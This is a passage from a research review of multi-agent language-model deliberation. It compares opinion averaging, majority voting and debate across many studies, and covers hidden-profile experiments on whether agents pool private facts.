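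Two other studies seem to support averaging, but neither is conclusive. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, the agents discussed what kind of person "Noah" is, a fictional topic chosen so that the models would have little prior knowledge. Over 20 rounds, DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot's formula almost perfectly. However, the five agents started at strongly positive, positive, neutral, negative and strongly negative, which average to neutral. The group would therefore have ended at neutral whether the agents averaged their opinions or moved toward a neutral leaning of the model's own.

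Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, had agents discuss whether a ship is still the same ship once every part of it has been replaced. They varied the starting split of opinion from 50–50 to 90–10 and found that the outcome depended on the split, the network and the model. Their procedure made some dependence on the starting opinions unavoidable. An agent could only accept, reject or ignore its partner's argument, and a fixed rule then moved its opinion by at most one step on a seven-point scale. The rule left both agents unchanged when they already held the same opinion, so a group that started unanimous would have stayed where it was, regardless of the underlying model's leaning.

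### Why the results on contested questions differ

One possible reason is the length of the discussions. Yang describes the groups in that paper as having run for few rounds, while Yazici and colleagues' groups ran for 80. Yang's formula assumes that agents keep returning to their starting opinion, so it continues to influence them however long they talk. But when Yang checked the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, their latest opinion influenced their next one far more than their first opinion did. If agents hold on only to their latest opinion, the influence of the first can fade as the discussion goes on.

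In that case, the pull compounds as it does over repeated rewrites. After *t* rounds,

*m*(*t*) − *p* = (1 − η)^*t* × (*m*₀ − *p*)

The slope is then (1 − η)^*t*, so it depends on when the experimenter stops. Suppose the pull η is 5% per round. After 5 rounds, 0.95⁵ or 77% of the difference between two groups' starting averages remains, and the experimenter sees mostly averaging. After 80 rounds, 0.95⁸⁰ or less than 2% remains, and the starting opinions seem irrelevant, even though the agents have behaved the same way throughout.

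Discussion length is probably only part of the explanation. Yang reports slopes close to 1 on debatable claims, noticeably above the 0.77 that a 5% pull would produce after 5 rounds, so the pull in those groups was probably weaker than 5%. A 1% pull would leave 95% of the difference after 5 rounds, which would be hard to distinguish from pure averaging, but only 45% after 80. The pull may also weaken over time. Brockers and colleagues found that most of the change happened in the first round or two and that all the influences they measured faded quickly. If the pull fades in larger groups too, a longer discussion won't necessarily bring the group closer to the model's opinion.

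The way agents communicate may matter more. Yazici and colleagues' agents wrote messages, while Yang's mostly exchanged numbers. In a separate check, Yang gave agents either a neighbour's opinion or an unattributed number. DeepSeek agents moved 0.47 of a point for each point of change in the neighbour's opinion and 0.50 for each point of change in the unattributed number. Claude agents moved 0.11 and 0.09 of a point. Agents that appear to average their opinions with others' may therefore be adjusting towards any number in the prompt.

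Yang also had groups of six discuss a claim in ordinary prose. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups remained split, with spreads between 59 and 76. Yet DeepSeek agents had responded most strongly to a single neighbour's number. A slope measured with numbers may therefore be of little use in predicting how the same model will behave in a written debate, and an agent that holds to its opinion in such a debate isn't averaging it with the others'.

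Finally, the studies used different versions of the models. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged on every topic in Yang's tests, while Yazici and colleagues' results come from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find out which difference between the studies matters, an experimenter could give one model the same contested topics, have some groups exchange numbers and others write messages, and measure the slope and the spread after 5, 20 and 80 rounds. For now, the written discussions give more reason to expect a pull towards the model's opinion on contested questions than Yang's averages do, though the strength of that pull varies with the model.

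### An assigned opinion is not evidence

Yang calls a consensus "real" if it comes from averaging and an "artifact" if it comes from the model's prior. The labels make sense for researchers who use agents to simulate human societies, because people who believe that the Earth is flat don't usually change their minds after a few exchanges. They make less sense for a group that is supposed to find the right answer. An agent believes that the Earth is flat only because the experimenter put a sentence in its prompt. The experimenter would have put it there whether or not it was true, so the assigned opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the group no evidence.

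Agents that weighed evidence perfectly would therefore ignore their assigned opinions, and their groups would have a slope of 0, but so would groups that returned to the model's leaning. The slope test can show that assigned opinions decided the outcome, but when they didn't, it can't show whether the evidence or the leaning did. On settled facts, a slope near 1 may also mean that the groups have gone wrong. DeepSeek groups whose starting estimates of the share of the Earth's surface covered by water averaged 15% finished at about 15%, although the model alone would have answered 71%.

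In some experiments, agents form their own starting opinions, which can reflect evidence. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave three agents the same list of symptoms and had each estimate the probabilities of different diseases. The agents then revised their estimates for five rounds, each seeing one other agent's answer. In many runs, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose above all three agents' starting estimates, which can't happen through averaging.

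Pokharel and Dantu explain the rise by giving each agent an "anchor", a hidden opinion that keeps influencing its answers. To test this, they estimated the anchors from two runs of a case and predicted the changes in a third. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average change. For Llama 3.1 70B, the anchor model scored 0.44, while averaging without anchors scored about 0.05. For Qwen3 32B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.08 with anchors and 0.10 without. For gpt-oss-20b, adding anchors made the predictions much worse, lowering the score from 0.13 to −0.94. Each model had only 30 runs across ten diseases.

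All three agents had read the same symptoms, so Llama's confidence can't have risen because they combined different facts. The rise might reflect the model's own leaning or a second look at the same evidence. The factory agents' opinions would also move outside their starting range if the agents pooled their facts, so an opinion outside that range could come from the evidence or from the model's leaning.

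A slope of 1 is no better as a sign of integration, even when agents form their own opinions. If the factory agents only average, they stay at 0.60. Suppose a second group runs on a model that leans YES at 2:1 instead of 3:1. With one fact each, its agents start at 0.50 and stay there if they only average. The slope across the two groups is then exactly 1, but the four facts together support 0.16 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. Groups that combined the facts perfectly would have a slope of about 0.5, which would count as a mixture of averaging and leaning under Yang's formula.

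## Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

Agents can produce a firm group answer without any discussion. If a model answers YES to a question with probability 0.6, the majority answer is YES 68% of the time with 5 independent runs and 85% of the time with 25. The runs within each group still split about 60 to 40, but a mild leaning looks like near-consensus to someone who sees only the group answers.

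Voting also raises the match rate. If the model's direct answer is YES, a single run matches it 60% of the time and a group of 25 matches it 85%. A group can therefore match that answer more often than a single run just because it has more members.

Majority voting helps only when the model leans toward the right answer. If a model answers YES 60% of the time, taking the majority of 25 votes raises accuracy from 60% to 85% when YES is right, but lowers it from 40% to 15% when NO is right. Voting can therefore lower a model's score on a test even if its average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority of 25 gets nearly every question in the first half right but less than 2% of those in the second, so overall accuracy falls to 51%.

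With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one to win a vote. If a model chooses it 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, it wins a five-vote poll 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

### Adding up the other agents' answers

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting accounts for most of the gains usually credited to multi-agent debate. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief is a Dirichlet distribution, defined by one count for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, the agent looks at all the agents' latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each.

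Suppose five identical agents start with counts of 3 and 2 and all see one another's answers. After one round, each agent's counts add up to ten, and its belief depends on how many of the five answers were right.

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3, 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 8% | 4, 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
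| 3 | 35% | 6, 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | 7, 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | 8, 2 | 0.8 |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6, which is where the agents began. Each later round also leaves the expected belief unchanged. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. A single debate may move the agents towards or away from the truth, but over many debates these changes cancel out.

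In this example, debate makes the final vote slightly worse. Before the round, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards, its expected accuracy falls to 66.7%, because all five have updated on the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears. This holds for identical agents that all hear one another, but it can fail when they communicate in a chain or ring. The more important assumption is that an answer adds 1 in the update whether it comes with a sound proof or a careless mistake. If the factory agents treated one another's messages this way, they would on average stay at 0.60, just as they would if they averaged their opinions. The theorem describes agents that treat messages as votes, and only experiments can show whether real agents do that.

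### One agent, five votes and a debate

Choi and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on seven tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a single agent, a vote among five agents, and the majority of five agents after two rounds of debate in which each agent read the others' responses.

| Task | Qwen: one | Qwen: vote | Qwen: debate | Llama: one | Llama: vote | Llama: debate |
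|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| School maths problems | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Medical exam questions | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 37.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
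| Choosing the better of two replies | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 44.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Average | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

On average, the vote beat both the single agent and the debate. But Qwen's result depends entirely on the two mathematical tasks, since debate equalled or slightly beat the vote on the other five. (Elsewhere the paper gives 52.4 for Qwen's debate on formal logic, which would put it just below the vote.) Each task has only 100 to 300 questions, so gaps of one or two points mean little. Debate's large losses on arithmetic are harder to dismiss, and they grew with more debate. Qwen was down to 67% after three rounds.

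With larger models, debate still scored about the same as a vote. On school maths, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with two rounds of debate, both far above the single agent's 75.7%. Debate among three GPT-4 agents scored within about two points of their vote on all four tasks tested. Giving the Qwen2.5-7B agents different professional roles helped debate a little on medical questions, where it scored 84.2% against 82.4% for the vote, but on school maths debate scored 13 points below the vote.

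These results fit the claim that voting accounts for most of the gain better than they fit the martingale model, in which discussion would leave the agents' average accuracy unchanged. Choi and colleagues describe that average as essentially flat from round to round. For Qwen on medical questions, it was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, their series begins at 54.0% in round 1, although a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%. If round 1 comes after the first exchange of messages, that exchange lowered accuracy sharply.

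Whether debate beats a vote can depend on how the answers are extracted from the agents' text. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's school-maths answers the way Du and colleagues had in the original debate paper, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they made every agent put its final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The first method had marked many correct answers wrong because the program failed to find them in the text, and this evidently lowered the vote's score more than the debate's.

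They also tried preventing agents from abandoning a right answer once they had given it. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, well above the vote. This method requires the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. The result also overstates what debate could achieve, because an agent that merely guessed again each round would improve too if the experimenter kept its first correct guess.

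### When one good reason outweighs several votes

Hu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion by allowing messages to contain more than a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two theories. In Hu and colleagues' theory, a hidden concept, such as the correct way to understand a problem, determines how probable each response is. An agent reads the others' responses, estimates how probable each one is under each concept, and multiplies these probabilities as in Bayes' theorem.

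Suppose a problem has two equally likely interpretations, one right and one wrong. Four agents each make a mistake that is twice as likely under the wrong interpretation, and the fifth writes a proof that is 100 times as likely under the right one. A vote would favor the wrong interpretation four to one, but combining the evidence gives odds of 100 × (1/2)⁴, or 6.25 to 1, in favor of the right one.

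Debate can beat the vote only if at least one agent starts with a response that fits the right concept better than any other, and some further technical conditions hold. The responses must also be independent of one another given the concept, and responses from copies of one model probably won't be. If seven agents had made the mistake instead of four, the odds would be 100/128 and the agents would reject the proof, even if the seven messages were one mistake repeated by copies of the same model.

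Yoa and colleagues concluded that debate is worthwhile only on some questions, and built a system to identify them. One agent, the leader, answers first, then consults other agents one at a time if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. These probabilities were related to accuracy on a set of maths problems. Answers in which every word had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for answers containing a word below 0.5.

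Choi and colleagues' symmetry assumption doesn't hold in Yoa and colleagues' design, because only the leader revises its answer and only when it is unsure. Without that assumption, discussion may raise or lower accuracy. Yoa and colleagues guarantee an improvement by assuming that the consulted agents sometimes supply a correct response, that the leader becomes more accurate when they do, and that it becomes no less accurate when they don't. For example, if the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, receives a correct response on half of those, and becomes 20 percentage points more accurate on that half, its overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points.

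The gains over voting are small. On three maths tests, the system scored 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than a vote among seven runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0 to 1.9 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini. On 198 difficult science questions it scored 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for the vote, a difference of about five questions. The reduction in computation is larger. On one maths test with Gemini, the system used 1,100 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for ordinary debate.

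### Diverse answers and stated confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep Choi and colleagues' counts but change what goes into them. Their first change is to generate ten starting answers and choose five that include as many different answers as possible, instead of taking five random ones. This drops the assumption that starting answers are random but doesn't change the later updates.

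The second change lets agents state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, so that a confident answer adds more to the counts than a doubtful one. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the five-agent example, suppose each right answer adds 1.2 and each wrong one adds 0.8. After one round, the expected belief in the right answer is about 0.64 instead of 0.60.

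Language models often state high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents on questions with known answers. They rewarded the agents for accurate confidence and for using the other agents' confidence well. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of a vote, in percentage points, averaged over the paper's eight benchmark scores. Two of the eight benchmarks are subsets of a third.

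| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −3.6 | −1.6 |
| Diverse starting answers | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Diverse answers, with training but no confidence | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Trained confidence | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Diverse answers and trained confidence | +2.4 | +2.5 |

When diverse starting answers were the only change, debate did worse than the vote in 5 of 16 comparisons. Diversity raised the chance that at least one of the five agents began with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama, but accuracy rose far less. It is evidently much easier to ensure that one agent starts with the right answer than to get the group to choose it. Selecting for variety also discards information that a vote uses. If eight of ten answers agree and the other two are different mistakes, the five selected answers will include both mistakes. In ordinary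 debates, the correlation between starting diversity and improvement was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama.

Stated confidence has better support. Debate with both methods combined beat the vote on all eight benchmarks for both models. Trained confidence alone also improved results on the two benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues kept out of the training, by 1.5 and 3.1 points for Qwen and by 6.2 and 5.0 for Llama. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the diverse method generates ten answers before debate begins and the results don't include a vote among the trained agents, which might have been more accurate to start with. Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the trained Qwen agents the same first answers as an ordinary debate. The trained agents corrected more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones.

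### Training agents to debate

In *Debate or Vote*, an agent doesn't examine the arguments it reads. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a "private critique", extra counts that reflect the agent's own judgment of the arguments. The agent's belief in the right answer rises, on average, if the critique favours that answer more strongly than the agent already did.

Suppose the critique adds two counts to the five from the agents' answers, and on average 1.6 of those two go to the right answer. The agent's existing belief of 0.6 would have given the right answer 1.2. The expected belief is now (3 + 3 + 1.6)/12, or about 0.63. Each later round has less effect because new counts join a growing total. The agents also become more alike as they read the same messages, which makes a final vote among them less useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why debate often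 helps in early rounds and then stops helping or does harm.

To improve the critique, Liu and colleagues trained each model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions. The model solves a maths problem eight times, reads one solution with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and then tries again. The training rewards correct answers both before and after the model reads the pair. They compared these models with ones that had ordinary training on the same problems. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests for five agents, before and after one round of debate.

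| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Debate training: vote | Debate training: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.7 | 61.6 |

The vote and the debate here use the same trained agents, so the agents' better first answers can't explain the gap between the two methods. For Qwen3-8B, debate went from 0.6 points below the vote to 4.9 points above it. Nearly all of that gain came from three contests with about a hundred problems in total. On the fourth test, which has 500 problems, debate beat the vote by only 0.2 points.

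The debate also used twice as many answers as the vote, because each of the five agents answered twice. When Liu and colleagues took a vote over 32 separate answers on each contest problem, and over 4 on the larger test, the debate-trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for the debate. This comparison isn't equal either, because the vote used more answers than the debate on the contests, but it shows that voting could match the debate's accuracy.

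### Groups of different models

Votes are worth less when the voters tend to make mistakes on the same questions. If every pair of voters has a correlation of ρ (rho) between their errors, *n* votes are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, and Liu and colleagues use it in an upper limit on a vote's error rate. At ρ = 0, five votes count as five. At ρ = 0.5, they count as 1.7, and no number of further votes can bring the total above 2.

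For separate runs of one model, this correlation arises because the model is more accurate on some questions than on others. The model in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its runs are independent on any given question, but over the whole test, one run's mistake makes another's more likely. The correlation is 0.375, so five votes are worth two independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that thirty draws were worth about 1.1 independent draws, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9.

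Discussion can also create correlation between agents' answers. In the five-agent example of added counts, the answers start out independent. After one round their correlation is 0.05, which makes the five votes equivalent to 4.2 independent ones. This made the vote less accurate even though the average belief had not changed.

Using different models can improve a vote if their mistakes overlap less. Three models whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1 independent votes, more than five runs with a correlation of 0.5. How much real models gain depends on this overlap, which Kim and colleagues found to be substantial even between models from different companies. Adding a much weaker model can lower accuracy, even if its mistakes differ from the others'.

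Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared asking several models once each with asking one model repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-11B estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs, without discussion. The median of one answer from each model was generally at least as accurate as repeated answers from a single model, although the repeated answers cost far more. On average, the median was closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so their errors partly cancelled out.

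A discussion between different models should be compared with at least a vote among them and the best member alone. Otherwise a group can seem to have reasoned well when its weaker members have only copied the strongest. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of different models exchanged feedback once. Both models became more accurate than they had been alone in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of about 7%. But both beat models that reviewed their own answers in only 9 settings, so much of the improvement may have come from having a second try. A larger model that judged each debate beat self-review in 20 settings. Two agents can't settle a disagreement by majority, so a fair vote would need more answers from each model. The mixed groups in DELIBTRACE would need the same kind of baseline.

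### What a gain over voting can show

If discussion reliably beats a vote on questions with known answers, the agents may well be checking one another's reasoning, but the simplest other explanation is that discussion produces more answers. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time and the majority of ten is right 73% of the time, with ties broken at random. Five agents that write two answers each would therefore need to beat 73%, not 68%, before any of the improvement could be attributed to their messages.

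Conformity can also raise accuracy. If the first majority on a test is usually right, agents that switch to its answer without reading its reasoning will be right more often than they were alone. Switching wouldn't improve on a vote over the same first answers, but it could if the agents also made new attempts between rounds. In a similar test, Choi and colleagues had agents that disagreed with the majority adopt its answer 30% of the time. Qwen's average accuracy rose from about 73% to 76% after two rounds, almost as high as the vote's.

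The most useful cases for testing whether discussion adds anything to a vote are those in which the first majority was wrong and the group ended up right. A vote or simple conformity would not usually produce that result. Comparing the group with agents that revise alone can rule out lucky second attempts.

Experimenters can test the messages by showing some groups only the other agents' answers and other groups the answers with their reasons. If accuracy is the same in both, the reasons added nothing. Replacing the reasons with irrelevant text of the same length would again serve as a control.

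Even if the genuine reasons helped, the result would have limited bearing on the factory example. In the benchmarks where researchers compared debate with voting, every agent received the same question and information, so the agents had no separate facts to combine. Spotting an error in an argument about shared information is a different task from changing an answer because another agent has mentioned a late permit.

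## Whether a fact known to one agent changes the group's answer

Hidden-profile tasks directly test whether facts known to only one agent change the group's answer. The facts given to every agent favour a wrong option, and only pooling the agents' private facts reveals the right one. A group that votes immediately, averages its members' opinions or follows its first majority will be wrong, however strongly its members agree. Barring luck, the group can be right only if agents share their private facts and those facts change other agents' answers. Accuracy on these tasks is therefore better evidence than agreement that the agents have combined their information.

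### The original experiment with people

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. They designed candidate A to be the best, with eight positive points and four negative, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every student read all the information. In the others, each student read all of A's negative points but only two of the positive points, a different two for each student. Most of the points against B, or against both B and C, were also given to only one student each. Together, the four students still had all the information.

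| What the students read | Students who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% of 18 |
| Divided facts that favoured B | 25% | 24% of 21 |
| Divided facts that favoured B for some, C for others | 21% | 12% of 17 |

Discussion did not increase support for A when the facts were divided. Only seven of those groups chose A, and each included at least two students who had preferred A from the start.

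Stasser and Titus explain this partly by the number of people who can mention a fact. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. They also expected people to bring up points that support the candidate they already prefer.

Their evidence about the discussions is indirect, because it comes from what students remembered afterwards. The students recalled more of the winner's good points than before, although most had read those points in advance. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, later found that three-person groups discussed shared facts more than private ones, but that only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

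### The same test with language models

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, HiddenBench, from 57 tasks that had passed their filter and eight more that they added, three of their own and five from experiments on people. In one task, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route: a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town, or the road up North Hill. The shared facts make North Hill look worst. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. It takes the first two facts together to rule out the bridge, and the last two together to rule out the tunnel. An agent may leave its fact out because it can't tell that the fact matters.

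The table shows the percentage of group members who chose the right option. The human participants were in 24 groups of four, divided between the two conditions, and each group chatted for up to 15 minutes.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | Alone with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
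| Average of 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8.2 to 21.7 (range) | 30.1 | 80.7 |

On the three shared tasks, discussion closed about half the gap between people's first answers and their full-information answers, but less than a third of the gap for GPT-4.1. On the full benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Pro closed more than half of its gap, while GPT-5-Nano did not improve with discussion. A model that did well with all the facts could still do poorly in a group. For example, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 points below its full-information accuracy.

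Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy after discussion was 51% in groups of three, 32% in groups of four and 2% in groups of seven. However, each group size had different tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Larger groups also had a harder job, because the task generator gave each agent one private fact and made every fact necessary. If each agent has a 70% chance of stating its fact, a group of three will state all its facts 34% of the time, and a group of seven 8% of the time.

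The problem persists in newer models. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran two-round HiddenBench discussions with three models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in 2026. They compared each group's vote with the answer of a "reader", a separate run of the same model that took no part in the discussion and decided from whatever notes it received. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

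| Model | Group's vote | Reader of the whole discussion | Reader with all the facts | Reader with no facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 22.1 | 70.3 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.8 | 33.8 | 61.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24.6 | 25.6 | 89.7 | 35.9 |

DeepSeek could solve nine tasks in ten with all the facts, but its groups solved only a quarter of them.

### Where the facts get lost

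The most common failure on HiddenBench is that agents don't state their private facts. Imel and colleagues searched the discussions for these facts stated in full and found between 0% and 2.4% of them, depending on the model. These figures understate what the agents shared, because the search missed paraphrases and the prompt asked for replies of one or two sentences. But a reader of the whole discussion did no better than the group, so the agents can't have shared much that was useful.

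Li and colleagues made every agent state all its information in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. They conclude that agents can integrate facts once they have them, and that groups fail because the facts don't come out in discussion.

Agents may also choose which facts to reveal. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, five agents compare two job candidates by counting the points in favour of each. All five read a briefing with three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent's private notes add one point for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it favours the weaker candidate by four points to three. Five such agents together have eight points for the weaker candidate and eleven for the stronger. Each agent can reveal one note per round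 for three rounds, just enough to reveal all its notes.

The paper measures separately how often the revealed notes are enough to determine the right answer and how often the group then gives it. GPT-4o-mini revealed enough notes more often, but was less likely to then give the right answer. Models that reason before answering used the revealed notes well, but tended to reveal notes that supported their own choice, much as Stasser and Titus expected of people. GPT-4o-mini therefore gained more from discussion, although it is the weaker model.

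This experiment also gives fairly direct evidence that private facts can change an outcome. The paper fits a mathematical model in which agents may hide their disagreement, adopt the majority's answer or reconsider when they see others disagree. The model leaves out the facts agents hold. It correctly predicts which settings gain more from discussion, but underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong first majority. The extra recoveries occur when hidden notes reach the other agents, an effect that the pooling explanation predicts and the interaction explanation omits.

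Agents that share every fact can still choose the wrong option, because a model may give the facts the wrong weight. Imel and colleagues built a second benchmark, CrossProfile, to study this. Each of its 60 cases has three options and twelve facts. Five facts support the right option, three support a rival and four are irrelevant. In one case, a hospital is buying scanners, and the rival supplier has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. The researchers made each of the three kinds of fact either shared or private without changing the wording, which gives eight versions of every case.

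A reader then received all twelve facts, each with a tag listing the agents who had stated it. The right answer was the same in every version, but accuracy depended on which agents had known which facts. When the supporting facts were private and the rival's were shared, as in a normal hidden profile, Qwen was right 54% of the time and DeepSeek 73%. Removing the tags raised these figures to 69% and 97%. The models had evidently treated a fact tagged with four names as stronger evidence than a fact tagged with one, although all four agents had it only because the researchers had given it to them.

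Facts can also disappear when a discussion is summarized. Imel and colleagues scripted HiddenBench discussions in which agents stated every fact, then had the model write a short summary for the reader. With Qwen, the reader was right 51% of the time from the summary, compared with about 70% from the full list of facts. With Llama, accuracy fell by only two or three points. DELIBTRACE found heavy losses of this kind when agents repeatedly rewrote their own posts. In ordinary HiddenBench discussions, though, the agents had left out most facts, so there was little to lose.

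### What gets private facts used

Telling agents to share helps, though less than forcing them to. On Li and colleagues' three original tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached 37% accuracy when told that they had different information and 47% when told to share everything. A single agent with all the facts reached 73%. Asking for cooperation or step-by-step reasoning left accuracy between 20% and 24%. Being warned that others had different information wasn't enough for the students in Stasser and Titus's study either.

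Imel and colleagues asked agents to state the concrete observations they had received before recommending an option. For Llama, a reader of the whole discussion was then right 56% of the time, up from 31%. Asking instead for a fuller reply raised accuracy to only 38%, which could be chance, so length alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. For Qwen, asking agents to state their observations made no detectable difference.

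Li and colleagues improved accuracy for all three models they tested by changing the discussion procedure. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with this procedure and with their other interventions on the same 18 tasks.

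| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| One agent summarizes every round | 24.1 | 71.3 | not tested |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| Every agent states all its facts first | 92.6 | 98.2 | not tested |

The table's scores for ordinary discussion are surprisingly low compared with the scores after discussion across all 65 tasks, which were about 34% for GPT-4.1 and 55% and 39% for the two Gemini models. The improvements would still be large against those scores, but smaller than in the table. A summary can only repeat what agents have said, so if Gemini-2.5-Flash improved with a summarizer, either its groups had already stated many of the facts they needed, or reading the summaries led them to state more.

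On the three original tasks, including one agent instructed to disagree in a group of four raised GPT-4.1 from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash from 89% to 31%. The dissenter apparently disrupted a Gemini discussion that was already working.

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, agents gained more from discussion when their prompt included the line "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and less when it included an instruction to value cohesion. Switching reasoning off in the same model also increased the gain, because agents with reasoning on were more likely to adopt the majority's answer, both in private and in public.

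The strength of each private fact matters too. The same paper found large gains from discussion on HiddenBench, where a private fact typically rules out an option and gives its owner a clear reason to object. Gains were small on a set of medical cases, where most private findings were neutral and even the crucial one was weak against the shared description. (Some of those groups had nobody who knew the crucial finding, so no amount of talking could have revealed it.)

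A more elaborate remedy is to have a controller steer the discussion. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the controller tracks how uncertain, divided and repetitive the group is. It can ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact, or ask the agent that disagrees most to explain why. Babu and colleagues report that this beat fixed and unstructured discussion on hidden-profile tasks across 12 models, and sometimes beat agents that had all the facts. The system's statistical guarantee covers only how well each step improves the controller's own score for the discussion, and a group can score well and still choose the wrong option.

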